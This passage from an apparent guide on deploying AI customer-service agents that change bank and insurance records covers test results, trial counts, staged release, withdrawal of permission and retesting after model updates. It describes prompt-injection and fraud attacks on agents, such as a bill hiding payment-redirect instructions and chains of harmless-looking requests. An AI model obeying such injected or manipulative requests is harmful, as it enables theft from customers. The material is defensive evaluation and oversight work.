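The retail improvement is also hard to attribute to the check. In the first comparison, only 29 of the 244 runs of conflict tasks entered the stricter procedure, so chance may account for some of the gain. The airline test has less of this problem because all 80 runs with Gemini 3.5 entered the procedure, but the test has only 20 conflict tasks.

Changing the simulated customer affected the results more than the method did. Replacing the model that played the customer raised the ordinary Gemini agent's retail result from 67 to 89 of 114 tasks. A company that changes its simulator between two tests could mistake a higher score for an improvement in the agent.

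In eight retail tasks that changed from failure to success, the average conversation grew from 36 to 74 seconds, tool calls roughly doubled, and the average number of customer messages rose from 6.3 to 7.0. The extra time and messages are worthwhile for changing a beneficiary but unnecessary for changing a newsletter address. The simulated customers were honest, so the study does not show whether the check stops thieves.

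### Hostile requests

Hostile instructions can come from the person in the chat or through prompt injection. AgentDojo, a 2024 test, covers prompt injection. Its simulated banking tasks include a bill containing instructions to redirect a payment. The test measures both whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the customer's real task, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly secure.

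*FraudBench* includes both kinds of attack, and most of its tasks involve a deceptive caller. Four agents each faced 107 attacks in the simulated bank. The share they handled safely ranged from 49.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 64.5 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table combines all four agents' results for the types of attack most closely related to account changes.

| Type of attack | Handled safely |
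|---|---:|
| Instructions hidden in records or messages | 27 of 36 |
| False authority, urgency or sympathy | 27 of 36 |
| Account takeover with stolen knowledge or recovery codes | 24 of 36 |
| Misuse of personal details obtained by phishing | 20 of 36 |
| A series of requests, where earlier ones make a later one unsafe | 25 of 68 |

The low result for series of requests fits the thefts described earlier, in which several steps looked ordinary on their own. An agent may refuse a request and then accept a slightly different one a minute later. The company's code can prevent this by recording the failed attempt on the account.

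These agents received the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its result fell to 51.0 percent.

The results are preliminary. Each agent tried each task once, and a language model judged the conversations. The judge could fail an agent for giving the wrong reason when referring a case to staff, so not every failure was a successful theft. It could also overlook a forbidden change the agent had already made. The test included no honest customers, so it did not measure how often agents refused valid requests. Both researchers work for LeanMCP, a company whose software handled the tests. The four agents do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

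Despite these weaknesses, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model as the only barrier to a thief. The company should also test the code without the model by sending it forbidden tool calls on dummy accounts and checking that it rejects every one. Repeating this test daily after release could have revealed the missing comparison behind the Instagram takeovers within a day.

### How many clean trials are enough

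If an agent makes no errors in 100 trials, it may still have an error rate of almost 3 percent. Suppose its true chance of a wrong change is p. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one change in 1,000 is wrong, the company needs

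n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 clean trials

The same calculation gave the figure of about 29,000 beneficiary changes earlier.

A good agent can fail this test by bad luck. One with a true error rate of one in 3,000 has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance. The company can decide in advance to allow some errors and run more trials:

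| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

Testers must choose the row before the trials start. If they instead add trials after each error until the results look good, the 95 percent figure no longer holds. If engineers fix the agent after an error, the count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

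Running 100 requests 30 times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials because, as the banking results show, an agent tends to succeed or fail repeatedly at the same task. The repetitions are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle requests outside the set. The company should draw its trials from real requests and count each kind of change separately, since 3,000 correct changes to postal addresses do not show that the agent will change beneficiaries correctly.

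The number of trials needed also depends on what share of errors reviewers catch. If they detect only 80 percent of wrong changes, the company needs 3,750 trials without a detected error.

The formula does not apply to fraud, because thieves choose their requests and repeat the ones that work. Even after 3,000 attacks have failed, more than one in 1,000 future attacks could succeed.

### A staged release

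Real requests are the best source of trials, and the company can use them before the agent has permission to change anything. In the first stage, the agent drafts each change while an employee handles the request as usual, without seeing the draft. A program compares the draft with the employee's change, and a second employee examines any differences, because the first employee may have made the mistake.

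The limits below are examples for a change that the company has decided the agent may eventually make. Each kind of change goes through the stages separately.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What widens its permission |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Propose changes that employees then make themselves | 3,000 drafts with no wrong write, and no forbidden call accepted by the code |
| Small caps | Save up to 50 changes a day, all of which an employee reviews the same day | 3,000 saved changes with no wrong write, which takes at least 60 days |
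| Wider limits | Save changes up to the hourly cap calculated earlier, with reviews of a random sample | Nothing further; another kind of change starts with drafts |

At every stage, the agent still needs whatever confirmation or approval the company requires for a change. The company should also set limits on missed writes and needless confirmations. Otherwise, an agent could reach the next stage by attempting only the easiest requests.

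The time needed to collect enough drafts depends on the number of changes a day. An insurer with 2,000 address changes a day can collect 3,000 drafts in two days, although checking them takes longer. With 20 beneficiary changes a day, it would need 150 days, so it may reasonably decide to let the agent only draft those changes.

Hsu and colleagues describe a similar progression. The agent at first only makes suggestions, then handles whole tasks but asks a person for help when it is uncertain, and finally acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. They see the risk in the handoff to a person, so the tests should include requests that the agent ought to pass on, and check that the employee receives the facts needed to decide.

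### When to withdraw permission

If the agent makes even one write without valid authority, it should immediately go back to producing only drafts. The code is supposed to make such a write impossible, so its occurrence means a check is missing or broken. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposed record for agents, where failing a minimum safety requirement blocks approval even if average performance is high.

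The company should set a numerical limit on wrong changes, because even a good agent will eventually make one. Random reviews alone are slow to detect a rising error rate. A weekly sample of 100 changes has an 87 percent chance of including at least one error if the rate rises to one in 50, but only an 18 percent chance if it rises to one in 500. The company should therefore also track how often customers press "Something is wrong", undo or dispute a change, or have post returned, and compare these rates with those from previous weeks.

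An employee on duty should be able to quickly withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and switch it back to drafts, without waiting for an engineer. The company should practise doing this. It also needs enough staff to take over the work, because a company that has dismissed most of its address team may hesitate to stop a faulty agent.

### What a model update requires

A new model may do better on average and still fail at a request the old one handled correctly. Hsu and colleagues tie their assessment to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools, access rights and operating environment. A material change to any of these can narrow the assessment or invalidate it. They distinguish such changes from changes that need only partial retesting and changes that have no effect.

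| Change | Retest before the agent resumes |
|---|---|
| New model | All saved tests, including hostile ones, then drafts and small caps again |
| New instructions or policy documents | All saved tests, then small caps |
| New tool or wider access | Direct tests of the code and all hostile tests, then drafts for the new kind of change |
| New wording in a fixed notice | A check of the notice |

The saved tests should include every past error, with the customer's personal details replaced. They are most useful for quickly rejecting bad updates. Passing them is weaker evidence that an update is good, because engineers who see the same tests repeatedly will tune the agent to pass them. To limit this, the company can hide some tests from those engineers and regularly add new requests.

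A company can keep the service running during a retest by letting the old model handle customers while the new one drafts changes for the same requests. This requires the supplier to keep the old version available and announce updates in advance, and the company should get both promises in the contract. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the company's code should detect the new version number and restrict the agent to drafting changes again.
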